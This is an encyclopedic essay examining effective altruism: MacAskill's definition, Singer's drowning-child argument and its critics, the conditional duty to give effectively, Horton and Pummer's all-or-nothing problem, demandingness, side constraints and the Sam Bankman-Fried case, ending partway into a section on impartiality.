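# Effective altruism as a moral project: the case for and against doing the most good, impartially considered

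## What effective altruism claims

Effective altruism is the project of working out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. People who take it up ask which charity, career or problem would let a fixed amount of money or time help others most, and they count the welfare of a stranger abroad as much as a neighbour's. The term also refers to a social movement that dates from 2011 and has thousands of members. Someone can pursue the project without having heard of the movement, and a critic can think the project is sound but the movement is badly run.

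The ideas behind effective altruism are older than its name. In the 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that affluent people ought to give far more than they do to prevent deaths from famine, for the same reason that a passer-by ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the organisations they believe most cost-effective. A sister group, 80,000 Hours, began offering career advice in 2011. The two groups wanted a joint legal body to hire staff, and in early December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had spent "a painfully long amount of time" on the choice, as MacAskill (2014) recalled in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*.

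### The definition

For some years "effective altruism" had no agreed meaning. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) collected five earlier definitions, which differed over whether it was a moral claim or an activity, and whether its aim was doing good in general or benefiting others. MacAskill's own definition has an intellectual part, using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how a given unit of resources can do the most good, and a practical part, using the findings to try to improve the world. "The good" provisionally means welfare, impartially counted, so MacAskill calls the definition tentatively impartial and welfarist, as well as non-normative, maximising and science-aligned.

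On this account, writing such a definition is closer to engineering than to discovery. MacAskill wanted a concept that matched what people in the movement do, and that was broad enough for many moral outlooks yet definite enough to guide action. Some of the reasons for the definition are facts about what the movement's leaders prefer or which wording attracts more pledges, and these can justify a definition without showing anything about morality.

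Maximising means choosing the option that does the most good. MacAskill's definition applies this only to resources a person has already devoted to doing good. If someone has set aside £500 for charity, maximising means finding the use of that £500 that helps most. The definition doesn't address whether they should have set aside £5,000. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, hold that genuinely trying to do the most good is enough, even without success, and that being an effective altruist, like being a fast runner, is a matter of doing the activity often or well enough.

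MacAskill uses "science-aligned" to mean relying on data, theoretical models and rigorous argument. Critics have sometimes taken the term to mean relying only on randomised controlled trials, which MacAskill agrees would be naive. No trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and experiments do not settle questions in ethics or decision theory.

The choice of welfare as the measure is more contentious. Welfare, or wellbeing, is what is good in itself for an individual, and welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on the welfare of individuals. On this view, the loss of a forest can be bad because of what it leads to for people and animals, but it is not bad in itself. MacAskill reached this position by ruling out the alternatives. If the definition allowed any view of the good, white supremacists could count as effective altruists.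 If it allowed only one precise theory, it would exclude many people already in the movement, who disagree about what makes outcomes good. Allowing every "reasonable" view would require a test of reasonableness, and would misdescribe a movement whose research organisations in practice look at wellbeing. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5 per cent wanted impartiality and welfarism in the definition and 25 per cent did not.

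The word "tentatively" reflects MacAskill's working assumption that, as the world now stands, the best ways of promoting welfare are broadly the best ways of promoting the good, whatever else the good includes. He would revise the definition if members became convinced otherwise. But he also thinks members are unlikely to correct an injustice when leaving it in place and doing something else would do more good overall. Someone who holds that injustice is bad in itself, apart from its effects on welfare, will find the assumption less neutral than "tentatively" suggests.

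Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, whoever has them and wherever they live. MacAskill also defines it formally. Two worlds with the same finite set of individuals are equally good if the individuals in one can be paired one-to-one with equally well-off individuals in the other. How good a world is therefore depends on its pattern of welfare, regardless of who has which level. For example, suppose Anya and Basilio are the only people in two worlds. In the first, Anya has 10 units of welfare and Basilio has 1; in the second, Anya has 1 and Basilio has 10. The worlds are equally good because each person in the first can be paired with the other person in the second, who has the same welfare.

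This requirement is weaker than it may look. It does not settle whether a world with welfare levels of 10 and 1 is better than a world with 5 and 5. Someone who adds up welfare will prefer the first, an egalitarian may prefer the second, and both satisfy the condition. So does a prioritarian who thinks an extra unit matters more for Basilio at 1 than for Anya at 10, provided they would give Anya the same priority if the positions were reversed. The condition also does not apply to comparisons between worlds with different people in them, so it leaves open how to value the creation of new lives. It may be stronger than MacAskill intends in one respect. Read literally, it rules out giving a hen's welfare less weight than an equal amount of a human's, although he lists the weighting of different creatures among the matters on which effective altruists may disagree.

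### The causes

Maximising and impartial welfarism together lead to cause neutrality, the willingness to work on whichever problem offers the most good. In practice effective altruists have settled on a few problems: global health and poverty, where a typical intervention is handing out bednets against malaria; the suffering of farmed animals, where campaigners press retailers to stop buying eggs from caged hens; and catastrophic risks, chiefly pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Priorities have shifted. In 2017, 41 per cent of respondents to a survey of the movement named extreme poverty as their top cause. In *EA Survey 2024*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) found AI risks level with global health and poverty at the top, and animal welfare among the highest-rated causes for the first time. Asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average about 37 per cent to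 near-term human causes, 35 per cent to causes concerned with the long-term future and 24 per cent to near-term animal causes.

The definition does not settle how to choose between such causes. Aggregation means combining gains and losses to different individuals into one overall judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether, for example, curing enough headaches could ever outweigh a death. Expected value is a way of handling risk by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives therefore has the same expected value as saving a thousand for certain. Cluelessness means having no justified view on which of two acts has better consequences overall, because so many of their effects are too distant to foresee. MacAskill and Pummer regard working out the best answers about aggregation and expected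 value as part of the project, so a person need not accept particular answers before joining.

### From a project to a duty

The first item on MacAskill's list is that effective altruism is non-normative, meaning that it consists of things people do rather than claims about what they ought to do. As a project, it cannot be false, though people can have better or worse reasons for joining it. Its defenders have stated the underlying idea in stronger and weaker forms, and an objection that defeats a strong form may not defeat a weaker one.

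The weakest claim is that a person may take up doing the most good with some of their resources as one project among others. A stronger, conditional claim is that anyone who gives should give where it does the most good, at least when this violates nobody's rights. Singer goes further in a 2015 statement that MacAskill quotes, writing that even a minimally acceptable ethical life involves using a substantial part of one's spare resources to improve the world, and that "a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can".

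A woman has £1,000 to spare and is fond of her local museum. If effective altruism is only a project, she may keep the money, give it to the museum or look for the most effective charity without breaking any of its rules. On the conditional claim, she may still keep the money, but if she gives it away, she should not choose the museum when another charity would do more good. On Singer's claim, she falls short of a fully ethical life if she keeps the money, unless keeping it lets her do more good later, and the same applies to her next £1,000.

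MacAskill had several reasons for defining effective altruism only as a project, without moral duties. In the 2015 survey of leaders, 80 per cent opposed including any duty to sacrifice in the definition and 12.5 per cent favoured it, while 70 per cent opposed including any normative claims at all and 20 per cent favoured it. A definition without duties is also compatible with any moral view, and it directs attention to how to do the most good, a question MacAskill considers more neglected and arguably more important than how much good one must do. Giving What We Can also found that presenting its pledge as an opportunity persuaded more people than presenting it as an obligation.

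Ordinary members were more divided than the leaders. In 2017, 56.5 per cent of survey respondents thought of effective altruism more as a "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7 per cent as an "opportunity". Two years earlier, 21 per cent had chosen "obligation", 34 per cent "opportunity" and 42 per cent "both". The later survey replaced "both" with "moral duty", and about as many people chose the new option as had chosen the old one (Gertsch 2017), so the change is not evidence of a surge in the sense of duty. Several readers of the results said they could not tell a moral duty from an obligation. Still, the figures show that a large share of members accept something stronger than the official definition.

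Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, points out an advantage of the conditional claim over Singer's. Giving more costs the giver more, which is a natural excuse for not doing it, but sending the same donation to a better charity usually costs nothing extra, so failing to do so looks more gratuitous. MacAskill nonetheless left the conditional claim out, while conceding that the case for omitting it was weaker than the case for omitting a duty to sacrifice. On some reasonable views, if giving is optional, it is also permissible to give to something less than the best. It is also hard to see a serious wrong when someone who has already given most of their money to the most effective charities gives a little to a less effective one that is dear to them.

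Chappell proposes a middle position called beneficentrism, which holds that the welfare of people in general matters a great deal and that working for it "should be amongst one's central life projects". Unlike MacAskill's definition, this is a moral claim, and it applies to people who give nothing as well as to those who give badly. Unlike Singer's claim, it leaves room for other central projects, special obligations to family and limits on what one may do to people. Chappell argues only that taking part is morally better than not taking part, not that it is obligatory. Even when every option is beyond the call of duty, some can be better than others, and a person who picks a lesser one makes a kind of practical mistake but gives no one else standing to complain.

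MacAskill and Pummer base their own case on a weaker claim. They find it hard to deny that everyone has some reason to benefit others, whoever they are, and that this reason is stronger when the benefit is larger, so that, other things being equal, it is strongest for whatever helps most. A year earlier, MacAskill had rejected a similar statement as a definition of effective altruism because it was too weak to be interesting. The two positions are consistent, since a weak premise can support a project without being what distinguishes it, but they invite the objection that the premise is trivial.

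### The difference from utilitarianism

Chappell also describes beneficentrism as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Utilitarianism is the theory that people should always do what produces the greatest total welfare. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on the value of its consequences. Critics often treat effective altruism as utilitarianism under a new name. MacAskill and Pummer call this a category mistake, because utilitarianism is a theory and effective altruism is a project. The two also differ in practice.

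| | Utilitarianism | Effective altruism, as defined |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | One must give up one's own interests whenever others would gain more | No claim about how much anyone must give |
| Side constraints | None at the level of principle | Do the most good without violating constraints |
| Theory of the good | Total welfare and nothing else | Welfare as a working assumption, with room for equality, for priority to the worse off and for the possibility of other goods |

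A side constraint is a limit on what one may do to people, even when crossing it would do more good. The table's entry on constraints comes from MacAskill and Pummer, who added the phrase "without violating constraints" in 2020. They had first replied to the worry about lying, stealing or neglecting one's family by saying that nobody need pursue the project all the time. They found that reply unsatisfactory because it implied that a perfect effective altruist, who never did anything else, would violate constraints. The amendment removes this conflict but does not specify the constraints, so people with different moral views will understand the project's limits differently.

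Even so, most members lean towards utilitarianism. In the 2017 survey, which drew more than 1,800 responses, 52.8 per cent chose utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent some other form of consequentialism. Another 5.2 per cent chose virtue ethics, which puts character first, and 3.9 per cent deontology, on which some acts are wrong however much good they would do. The remaining 25.5 per cent had no opinion or did not know the terms. The results for 2015 were nearly the same. Rethink Charity (2019), which ran the survey, put the share identifying with consequentialism at 80.7 per cent in 2019. This may not be a real rise, because the share was already about 88 per cent in 2017 among those who named any theory. The comparison depends heavily on how each survey treated people without an opinion. None of the samples was random, and MacAskill met one respondent who took "utilitarianism" to cover any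 moral theory that a utility function can represent.

The figures describe members' beliefs and do not make the project itself utilitarian, but members probably find some arguments more obvious than outsiders do. Although members largely agree on a broad family of moral theories, they disagree about what matters most. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents to the 2024 survey whether effects on the very distant future matter more than anything else when trying to do good. The average answer was neutral, and opinion fell into two camps.

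## From rescuing a child to doing the most good

Nobody has to join effective altruism as a project, but many effective altruists think they have a duty to help strangers. The best-known argument for such a duty is in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had driven at least nine million people in East Bengal from their homes. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of Concorde's unrecoverable development costs had already passed £275 million.

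### Singer's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. Affluent people can prevent such suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, and much of what they would give up is not of comparable importance.
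4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer assumes the first premise and tells readers who reject it that they need not read further. The third premise is factual, and Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* divides it into the claims that donations to effective charities prevent the suffering and that many of the things people buy are morally insignificant. Singer's example is clothes that people buy to look well dressed when their old ones would keep them warm.

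The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which has a strong and a moderate version. The version above is the strong principle. The moderate principle says that if we can prevent something *very* bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Suppose a father could save a stranger's life with the money he has put aside for his daughter's music lessons. The strong principle requires him to do so because the lessons are not comparable in moral importance to a life, but the moderate principle does not, since the lessons still have some moral significance.

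Singer illustrates the moderate principle by imagining that he walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy his clothes, which is insignificant, and the child's death would be very bad, so he ought to wade in. Singer thinks the strong principle is correct, but he offered the moderate one because he thought nobody could deny it and because it would transform rich societies anyway.

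Singer later came to doubt the moderate version. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that "morally significant" needs explaining, and in a postscript Singer agreed that someone could regard being fashionably dressed as significant without being obviously irrational. The moderate principle therefore requires people to give up only what they themselves consider insignificant. Singer still thought it would apply to most people, since most would admit to spending considerable sums on things they consider trivial, but he concluded that it made the duty too easy to avoid. The argument then depends on the strong principle, which is much easier to reject.

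The pond example does not establish either principle by itself. A reader can agree that we should save the child but justify this with a narrower rule, such as a duty to rescue people one comes across in an emergency. Singer therefore needs to show that the differences between rescuing the child and donating do not matter morally.

### The pond and the donation

Distance is the most obvious difference. Singer replies that any principle of impartiality or equality rules out discounting people just because they are far away. He grants that we may know better how to help someone nearby, which would be a reason to start there. But observers and relief workers can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could deliver it on their own street. Distance therefore matters only when it affects what a helper can achieve. It is hard to defend the view that distance matters in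 itself. If a passer-by could save a child in another country by pressing a button at the edge of the pond, the distance would not excuse walking on.

Another difference is that millions of people could give to famine relief, whereas the passer-by may be alone. Singer thinks one's obligation to rescue the child would plainly be no weaker if other bystanders had seen the child and done nothing. He gives more attention to a subtler version of the objection. If everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and nobody has reason to give more than others in the same position, so nobody need give more than £5. This conclusion would follow only if everyone else actually gave £5, which they won't do.

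This reply seems to imply that everyone should give as much as possible, but if everyone did, the fund would receive more than it could use. Singer answers that this would happen only if everyone gave at once without expecting the others to give. If people give at different times, later donors can see how much the fund still needs. Other people's behaviour affects the duty by changing how much need remains. Having to make up for others' neglect may still feel unfair, but that unfairness is a weak reason to leave a second child in the water when the rescuer would only get their trousers wet.

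The essay gives little attention to uncertainty, which weakens the duty to help but doesn't abolish it. The passer-by can see the child and will probably save it, while a donor sees neither the recipient nor the result. Chappell cites an October 2023 estimate that every $5,000 donated to the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, saves a child's life on average. A $100 donation would then have roughly a one-in-fifty chance of saving a life. If the passer-by would ruin $100 worth of clothes and had only a one-in-fifty chance of reaching the child in time, many people would still think the passer-by should try, though with less confidence than in the original case.

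Donating to a charity is less like rescuing a child from a pond than those figures suggest. A charity's average result per dollar may differ from the expected result of one more donation, and philosophers dispute how closely the two are linked. Aid can also have harmful side effects, which the pond example leaves out. Singer's principle allows for both points, since he says there is no obligation to give aid unless it is likely to work.

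The most troublesome difference for Singer is that the demand to give repeats. The passer-by saves one child and goes home, but the morning after a donor gives $100, another $100 would do as much good, so the principle applies again. No single gift is a large sacrifice, but a lifetime of them may be. *Whether and Where to Give* (Pummer, 2016) suggests that a person's total sacrifice over their life may excuse them from helping, so that someone who has already sacrificed a great deal for others may refuse to sacrifice even a little more. This limit is plausible, since someone who rescued a drowning child every day for years could reasonably say at some point that they had done enough. But they could not say so on the first day, and most affluent people have given too little for this limit to excuse them.

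The pond case therefore supports a duty to help distant strangers, even at some sacrifice. Distance and the number of other people who could help do little to weaken this duty. Uncertainty reduces its force, and because the need for help recurs, there is probably a limit to how much sacrifice it requires in total.

### From helping to helping as much as possible

Singer's pond case involves only one child, so it cannot show whom to help when a rescuer could save either a few people or many. Pummer uses Ord's commonly cited comparison, in which $40,000 could either train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for two thousand people in Africa. A donor who pays for the guide dog has helped a stranger at considerable cost, so Singer has to explain what, if anything, that donor has done wrong.

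The moderate principle does not require paying for the surgery, because it requires action only when nothing morally significant is sacrificed, and leaving the American without a dog is a morally significant loss. The strong principle does require it, provided that one person's loss is not comparable to two thousand people's. That condition depends on a view about adding up benefits to different people, which the pond example does not include. Singer takes this extra step with little comment, saying that aid should be of whatever type is most effective, and that a person who thinks population control would prevent more famine than food aid should support population control.

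People who reject the strong principle may still hesitate to say that donors can give wherever they like. In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) defend the conditional duty to give, if one gives at all, where the gift does the most good. They begin from the claim that it is wrong to sacrifice one's arm to save one stranger when the same sacrifice would save five. From such cases they derive the general principle, Costless Good, that it is wrong to incur a cost to promote a good when the same cost would promote a greater one.

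Pummer's 2016 version of the case involves two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop only one of them, by putting your arm on the track. Because you would lose the arm, it is permissible to do nothing. Yet it seems wrong to save the one person when you could have saved the hundred by losing the same arm. If so, helping can be optional even when the choice of whom to help is not. Pummer asked at least three hundred people about the opposite view, that a person who may keep their money may give it to any charity they choose, and estimates that about half found it plausible.

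### The all or nothing problem

A duty to help only in the best way can seem to discourage helping at all. Horton (2017), in *The All or Nothing Problem*, sets out the difficulty. Two children are about to die under a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both at exactly the same cost. Three claims then conflict:

1. It is permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great.
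2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving the other would cost nothing more.
3. Someone who won't save both ought to let both die.

The first two claims seem true, but they appear to lead to the third, which seems monstrous. The argument relies on a bridge principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. On this principle, because doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, someone who refuses to save both should do nothing.

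Charity has a similar structure. Suppose Priya has £1,000 and is morally permitted to keep it. She could give it to a charity that would do some good or to one that would do a hundred times as much. If giving to the first is wrong but keeping the money is not, a donor who won't consider the second charity should apparently spend the £1,000 on herself, a conclusion that an effective altruist could hardly welcome.

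A consequentialist avoids it by rejecting the first claim. On this view, saving both children is compulsory, and someone who won't save both should at least save one. This is consistent, but it requires people to give up their arms for strangers.

Horton's solution depends on what the agent is willing to do. A person who is willing to lose their arms to save one child cannot use that loss as an excuse for leaving the other, so they ought to save both and, failing that, should save one. Only a person who is unwilling to save either may do nothing. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with this. It implies that nobody ever goes beyond the call of duty by making a sacrifice for others, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it and was therefore obliged to. It also requires less of people who are less willing to help.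 Suppose two people both keep their arms and let the children die. One was torn, and willing until the last moment to make the sacrifice; the other never considered it. On Horton's account, only the first acted wrongly.

Pummer rejects the bridge principle instead. In one of his examples, pressing one button saves a hundred children, and pressing another saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button means dying in agony, so you may refuse to press either. But if you are going to press one, it seems wrong to choose the first and let the other child lose a foot for no reason. The bridge principle then implies that someone who won't press the second button must let all hundred children die, which is absurd.

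Pummer instead proposes conditional permissions. After setting aside the options they are not going to take, a person may choose the morally best remaining option or any other that was permissible from the start. If you are not going to save both children, you may save one, which is now the best option, or neither, which was always permissible. If you are going to save at least one, you ought to save both, because that is the best remaining option and the only one that was permissible from the start. The rule also applies to longer lists of options. Priya should give to the best charity or keep her money; if she rules out the best, she may give to the second best or keep her money, and so on.

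In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, McMahan (2018) tests the problem with the case of a racist who could save either a white person alone or both a white and a black person, at the same great sacrifice to himself. The racist is willing to save the white person but refuses to save the black person. McMahan cannot believe that morality requires the white person to die because of the racist's attitudes. He suggests that saving only the white person is wrong, because the racist ought to save both, but not impermissible, because it is better than saving nobody, which is permissible. He admits he is not confident that this makes sense. Pummer reaches a similar verdict without claiming that an act can be wrong but not impermissible.

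A purely scalar view, which ranks acts from better to worse without calling any of them wrong, avoids the problem. Saving two children is better than saving one, which is better than saving none. But on this view, we cannot say that someone does wrong by leaving the second child to die when saving that child would require no further sacrifice.

| Answer | Saving neither | Saving only one | If you won't save both |
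|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Wrong | Wrong | Save one |
| Horton | Permissible only if you are unwilling to save either | Wrong | Save one, if you are willing to |
| McMahan | Permissible | Wrong, but not impermissible | You may save one |
| Pummer | Permissible | Wrong | Save one or neither |
| Purely scalar view | Worst | Better | Saving one is better |

Pummer's answer gives up the least of the five, because it keeps both plausible claims and rejects only the bridge principle, which his example of the coals had already made doubtful.

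#### Whether donors are like rescuers

McMahan, who supports effective altruism, doubts that the rescue cases apply to ordinary donations. In an example by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, someone enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. McMahan thinks this is wrong because the rescuer has already taken the risk by going in, so saving the child would require no further sacrifice. In a second version, the bird is near one entrance and the child near another, and there is time to use only one, so the rescuer must choose whom to save before taking the risk. Donors are in the same position, because they choose a charity before they part with the money. McMahan concludes that his explanation of why the first rescuer acts wrongly does not extend to donors.

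He concedes that it is hard to believe a rescuer's duty could depend on which door the child is near. Pummer's train case strengthens that doubt. There, too, you choose before you make the sacrifice, because you still have your arm when you decide which track to put it on, and saving the one person still seems wrong. Timing may explain part of what is wrong in Kagan's case, but probably not all of it.

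McMahan has a better point about attachment. The American hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, left an estate worth between $3 billion and $8 billion, most of it to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. McMahan thinks that most of the money was not morally hers to dispose of. But giving whatever part was hers to people would have required an extra sacrifice, because she cared about dogs and apparently disliked most people. Many donors have kinder reasons for favoring a cause, such as a relative's death from a particular disease. If giving is optional because it requires a sacrifice, donors should not be required to choose the better gift when it demands a further sacrifice.

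Pummer replies with another version of the trains, in which saving one person means losing an arm, and saving the hundred means losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one. A slight preference for one cause therefore does not justify doing much less good, although Pummer accepts that the principle becomes less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows. He also allows that a donor may choose a charity close to their heart when it does only slightly less good than another.

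The conditional duty is therefore strongest when the donor cares equally about the charities. Someone who wants to prevent blindness, and has no preference between two organisations that do so, should not choose the one that achieves a hundredth as much. The duty is weaker when a donor would have to abandon blindness for malaria, and weaker still when the alternative is a cause they do not care about. Cause neutrality requires donors to treat all these choices alike, but the rescue cases do not show that they must.

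Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, argues for another limit on what rescue cases can show. If they show only how we should respond to people's claims to be helped, their lesson would not apply to every optional act of kindness, and we might not always have to save the greater number. A donor choosing between an art gallery and an opera house would then have no duty to work out which does more good.

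Some critics also worry that the conditional duty would backfire, because people who feel guilty about giving to the wrong charity may stop giving. Pummer answers that bad effects would not make the view false and may not outweigh the good ones. If the best charities do a hundred times as much good per pound as the rest, one donor who switches to them makes up for ninety-nine who give the same amount and stop. Nobody has established how many donors would switch or stop. Pummer also suggests that it is permissible to stop giving to avoid the cost, but perhaps not merely as an easy way to avoid doing wrong.

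### What the duty costs

Suppose that Dana earns $50,000 a year. Under Singer's strong principle, she should keep giving until a further gift would cause as much suffering to her or her dependants as it would relieve. At the 2023 estimate of roughly $5,000 to save a life, she could justify buying very little for herself. If she could stay healthy and keep her job on $20,000, she should give away the other $30,000, enough to save about six children a year. Singer accepted that the principle would reduce donors to nearly the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. He also accepted that it implied working full time to relieve suffering, with allowance for exhaustion only because tired people help less.

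Under the moderate principle, Dana would owe whatever she spends on things she herself considers trivial, which might be $8,000 a year. Under a 10 per cent pledge, she would give $5,000 a year, enough to save about one child's life, and $200,000 over a forty-year career at the same salary. The pledge is easy to remember and keep, but no argument from the pond case leads to the figure of 10 per cent. A flat percentage also requires less sacrifice from people with higher incomes. Someone who earns $500,000 and gives a tenth still has $450,000.

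On the scalar view that Chappell finds attractive, it is better for Dana to give $5,000 than nothing, better still to give $10,000, and there is no particular sum at which she has done her duty. Chappell thinks it may be reasonable to criticise a comparatively wealthy person who gives nothing, but not everyone who falls short of the impartial best. Defenders of this view do not need to justify a precise threshold, but they also cannot tell Dana how much she *must* give. She may reasonably want an answer, because most people think the passer-by at the pond must go in.

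Singer did not regard the size of the demand as an objection. People do not ordinarily condemn those who buy luxuries instead of giving to famine relief, but he was criticising ordinary judgements, so he did not accept them as evidence against him. He also quoted Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that whatever a man has in superabundance he owes to the poor, to show that his conclusion would not always have seemed outlandish. Others had argued that if a moral code demands too much of ordinary people, they will stop obeying any of it. Singer thought this unlikely, because what people find possible depends on what those around them do, and where giving 5 per cent counts as generous, giving half will sound absurd. He added that this worry concerns what we should demand of others, not what we ought to do ourselves.

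That reply works only for someone who already accepts the strong principle. For everyone else, the fact that a principle would require nearly all of Dana's spare money and time is some evidence against it, in the same way that the drowning child is evidence for it. Singer cannot rely on the reader's intuition at the pond and give no weight to the equally common intuition that a person may have a life of their own. (Bernard Williams's related complaint, that such demands attack a person's integrity, is as much about impartiality as about cost.)

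Even so, rejecting the strong principle does not make giving optional. On Pummer's account, people are excused from helping mainly by the sacrifice it would require, and muddy shoes are too small a sacrifice to count. He notes that Andreas Mogensen, MacAskill and Ord have argued that giving money usually reduces the donor's wellbeing by less than people assume. If they are right, donors have less of an excuse than they tend to think, and giving up Dana's first few hundred dollars is closer to the muddy shoes than to the crushed arms. Berg (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from what she calls an asymmetry between "effective" and "altruism". Effective altruists ask a lot about how well people give and much less about how much. Berg examines the usual explanations, including the appeal to demandingness and the claim that effective altruism is only a project, and concludes that effective altruism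 is, or ought to be, more demanding than some of its proponents say. McMahan also suggests that supporters might do better to argue that morality demands more, rather than rely on conditional duties.

### Wrongful means

Another worry, besides how much good a person must do, is what they may do to achieve it. In the 2022 essay *Why I Am Not an Effective Altruist*, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argued that the movement's utilitarian core leads to repugnant conclusions, such as approving of a surgeon who secretly kills one patient and uses the organs to save several others. Hoel thinks effective altruists avoid these conclusions by diluting the theory, and that if they dilute it enough, little remains except ordinary charity.

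Singer's principle does not support the surgeon's method. It requires us to prevent bad things only when we can do so without, among other things, "doing something that is wrong in itself". The wording is ambiguous, because the rest of the sentence refers to things "comparable in significance" to the harm we could prevent, and a reader might conclude that a small wrong is acceptable for a large enough benefit. On either reading, the principle covers when we must act and does not give us permission to do whatever saves the most lives. Singer leaned towards utilitarianism but wrote the argument for people who did not.

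A defender of side constraints can answer Hoel more directly. Someone who refuses to kill a patient for their organs may believe that people have rights and that doing good is one moral aim among others, which is not a watered-down version of utilitarianism. Chappell applies this to earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the earnings. Working as a hitman may violate constraints that no amount of giving can offset, but most careers do not, and people can choose among those. Hoel's objection is much stronger against someone who accepts the utilitarian core and follows the rules only because breaking them usually turns out badly.

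Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raises a more practical concern from inside the movement in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argues that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists are trying to maximise "good", but they cannot define it precisely or measure it reliably, and they disagree about it. Some think a future with more people is better and others think nearly the opposite, so the two groups would be enemies if both maximised without restraint.

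Karnofsky expects honesty and promise-keeping to suffer first. It is unclear whether utilitarianism requires a fundraiser to be honest when exaggeration would bring more money to a good charity. Suppose 80 per cent of utilitarian effective altruists decided that it requires honesty and the other 20 per cent disagreed. Karnofsky thinks the community would then have noticeably low integrity, and since honesty works better when others are honest too, some of the 80 per cent might change their minds.

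A natural reply is that a person who maximised properly would avoid deceit and broken promises, because they are bad ways to maximise. Karnofsky mostly agrees that they would be bad for any plausible goal, but he does not think the case will persuade everyone, and the few who remain unpersuaded can do great harm. He also points out that promoting a goal can make it harder to achieve. Someone can consistently believe that dishonesty makes the world worse and that teaching thousands of people to maximise the good will make some of them dishonest.

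In his September 2022 post, published ten weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, he thought that members mostly avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values, and he gave the ideas themselves little credit. One reader objected that the stronger pressure was towards moderation, since members want to be liked and to live normal lives, and that moral uncertainty is also a reason for moderation.

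### The case of Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the world's best-known practitioner of earning to give. He had gone into finance after MacAskill suggested the idea to him. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers could not withdraw their deposits because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) records that within about a week of the sentencing, the philosopher Leif Wenar had published an essay in *Wired* whose headline called for putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial" as well.

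Bankman-Fried's statements about ethics are inconsistent. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would take it, and would keep taking it. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, but after ten rounds the chance that anything survives is about one in 840. At his trial Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit that framework. But in November 2022, in messages to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at *Vox*, he agreed that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, though he said it was not entirely one.

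If the last statement is the most accurate, a dishonest financier used a charitable movement to improve his reputation, as others have used churches and museums, and the movement's leaders trusted him too readily. In that case, the fraud is little evidence for or against any moral theory. If Ellison's account is accurate, he may have believed that the expected benefits justified the risk to his customers, or he may have believed it when it suited him.

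Effective altruism with side constraints forbids what Bankman-Fried did. MacAskill and Pummer's phrase "without violating constraints" leaves many cases open, but it rules out secretly using other people's deposits. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to promise most customers the dollar value their accounts had when FTX collapsed, but on this view he still wronged them. Utilitarianism does not forbid fraud in principle, though most utilitarians would say this fraud was a mistake even by their own standard, given how likely discovery was and how much damage would follow. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends on an estimate of probabilities, which Bankman-Fried himself was making at the time.

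Karnofsky's worry fits the second reading of the case well, and the collapse made him less confident that members' good sense would be enough. One fraud cannot show that maximisers are more likely than other people to steal, since plenty of financiers with no interest in moral philosophy commit fraud. But the case does show how a side constraint differs in practice from a rule that a person keeps only because it usually has good effects. Someone will break such a rule when confident that this time is an exception, as people about to gamble with other people's money often are.

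## Counting everyone equally

A duty to help strangers doesn't settle how much a stranger should matter compared with a friend, a compatriot or an animal. Effective altruists answer with impartiality, but people use that word for several attitudes, and much of the hostility to their kind of impartiality comes from mistaking it for another. By the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality*, a person is impartial in some respect towards a group if it makes no difference to their actions which members of the group benefit. A professor can therefore be impartial among her children at home and among job candidates at work, while caring far more about her children.

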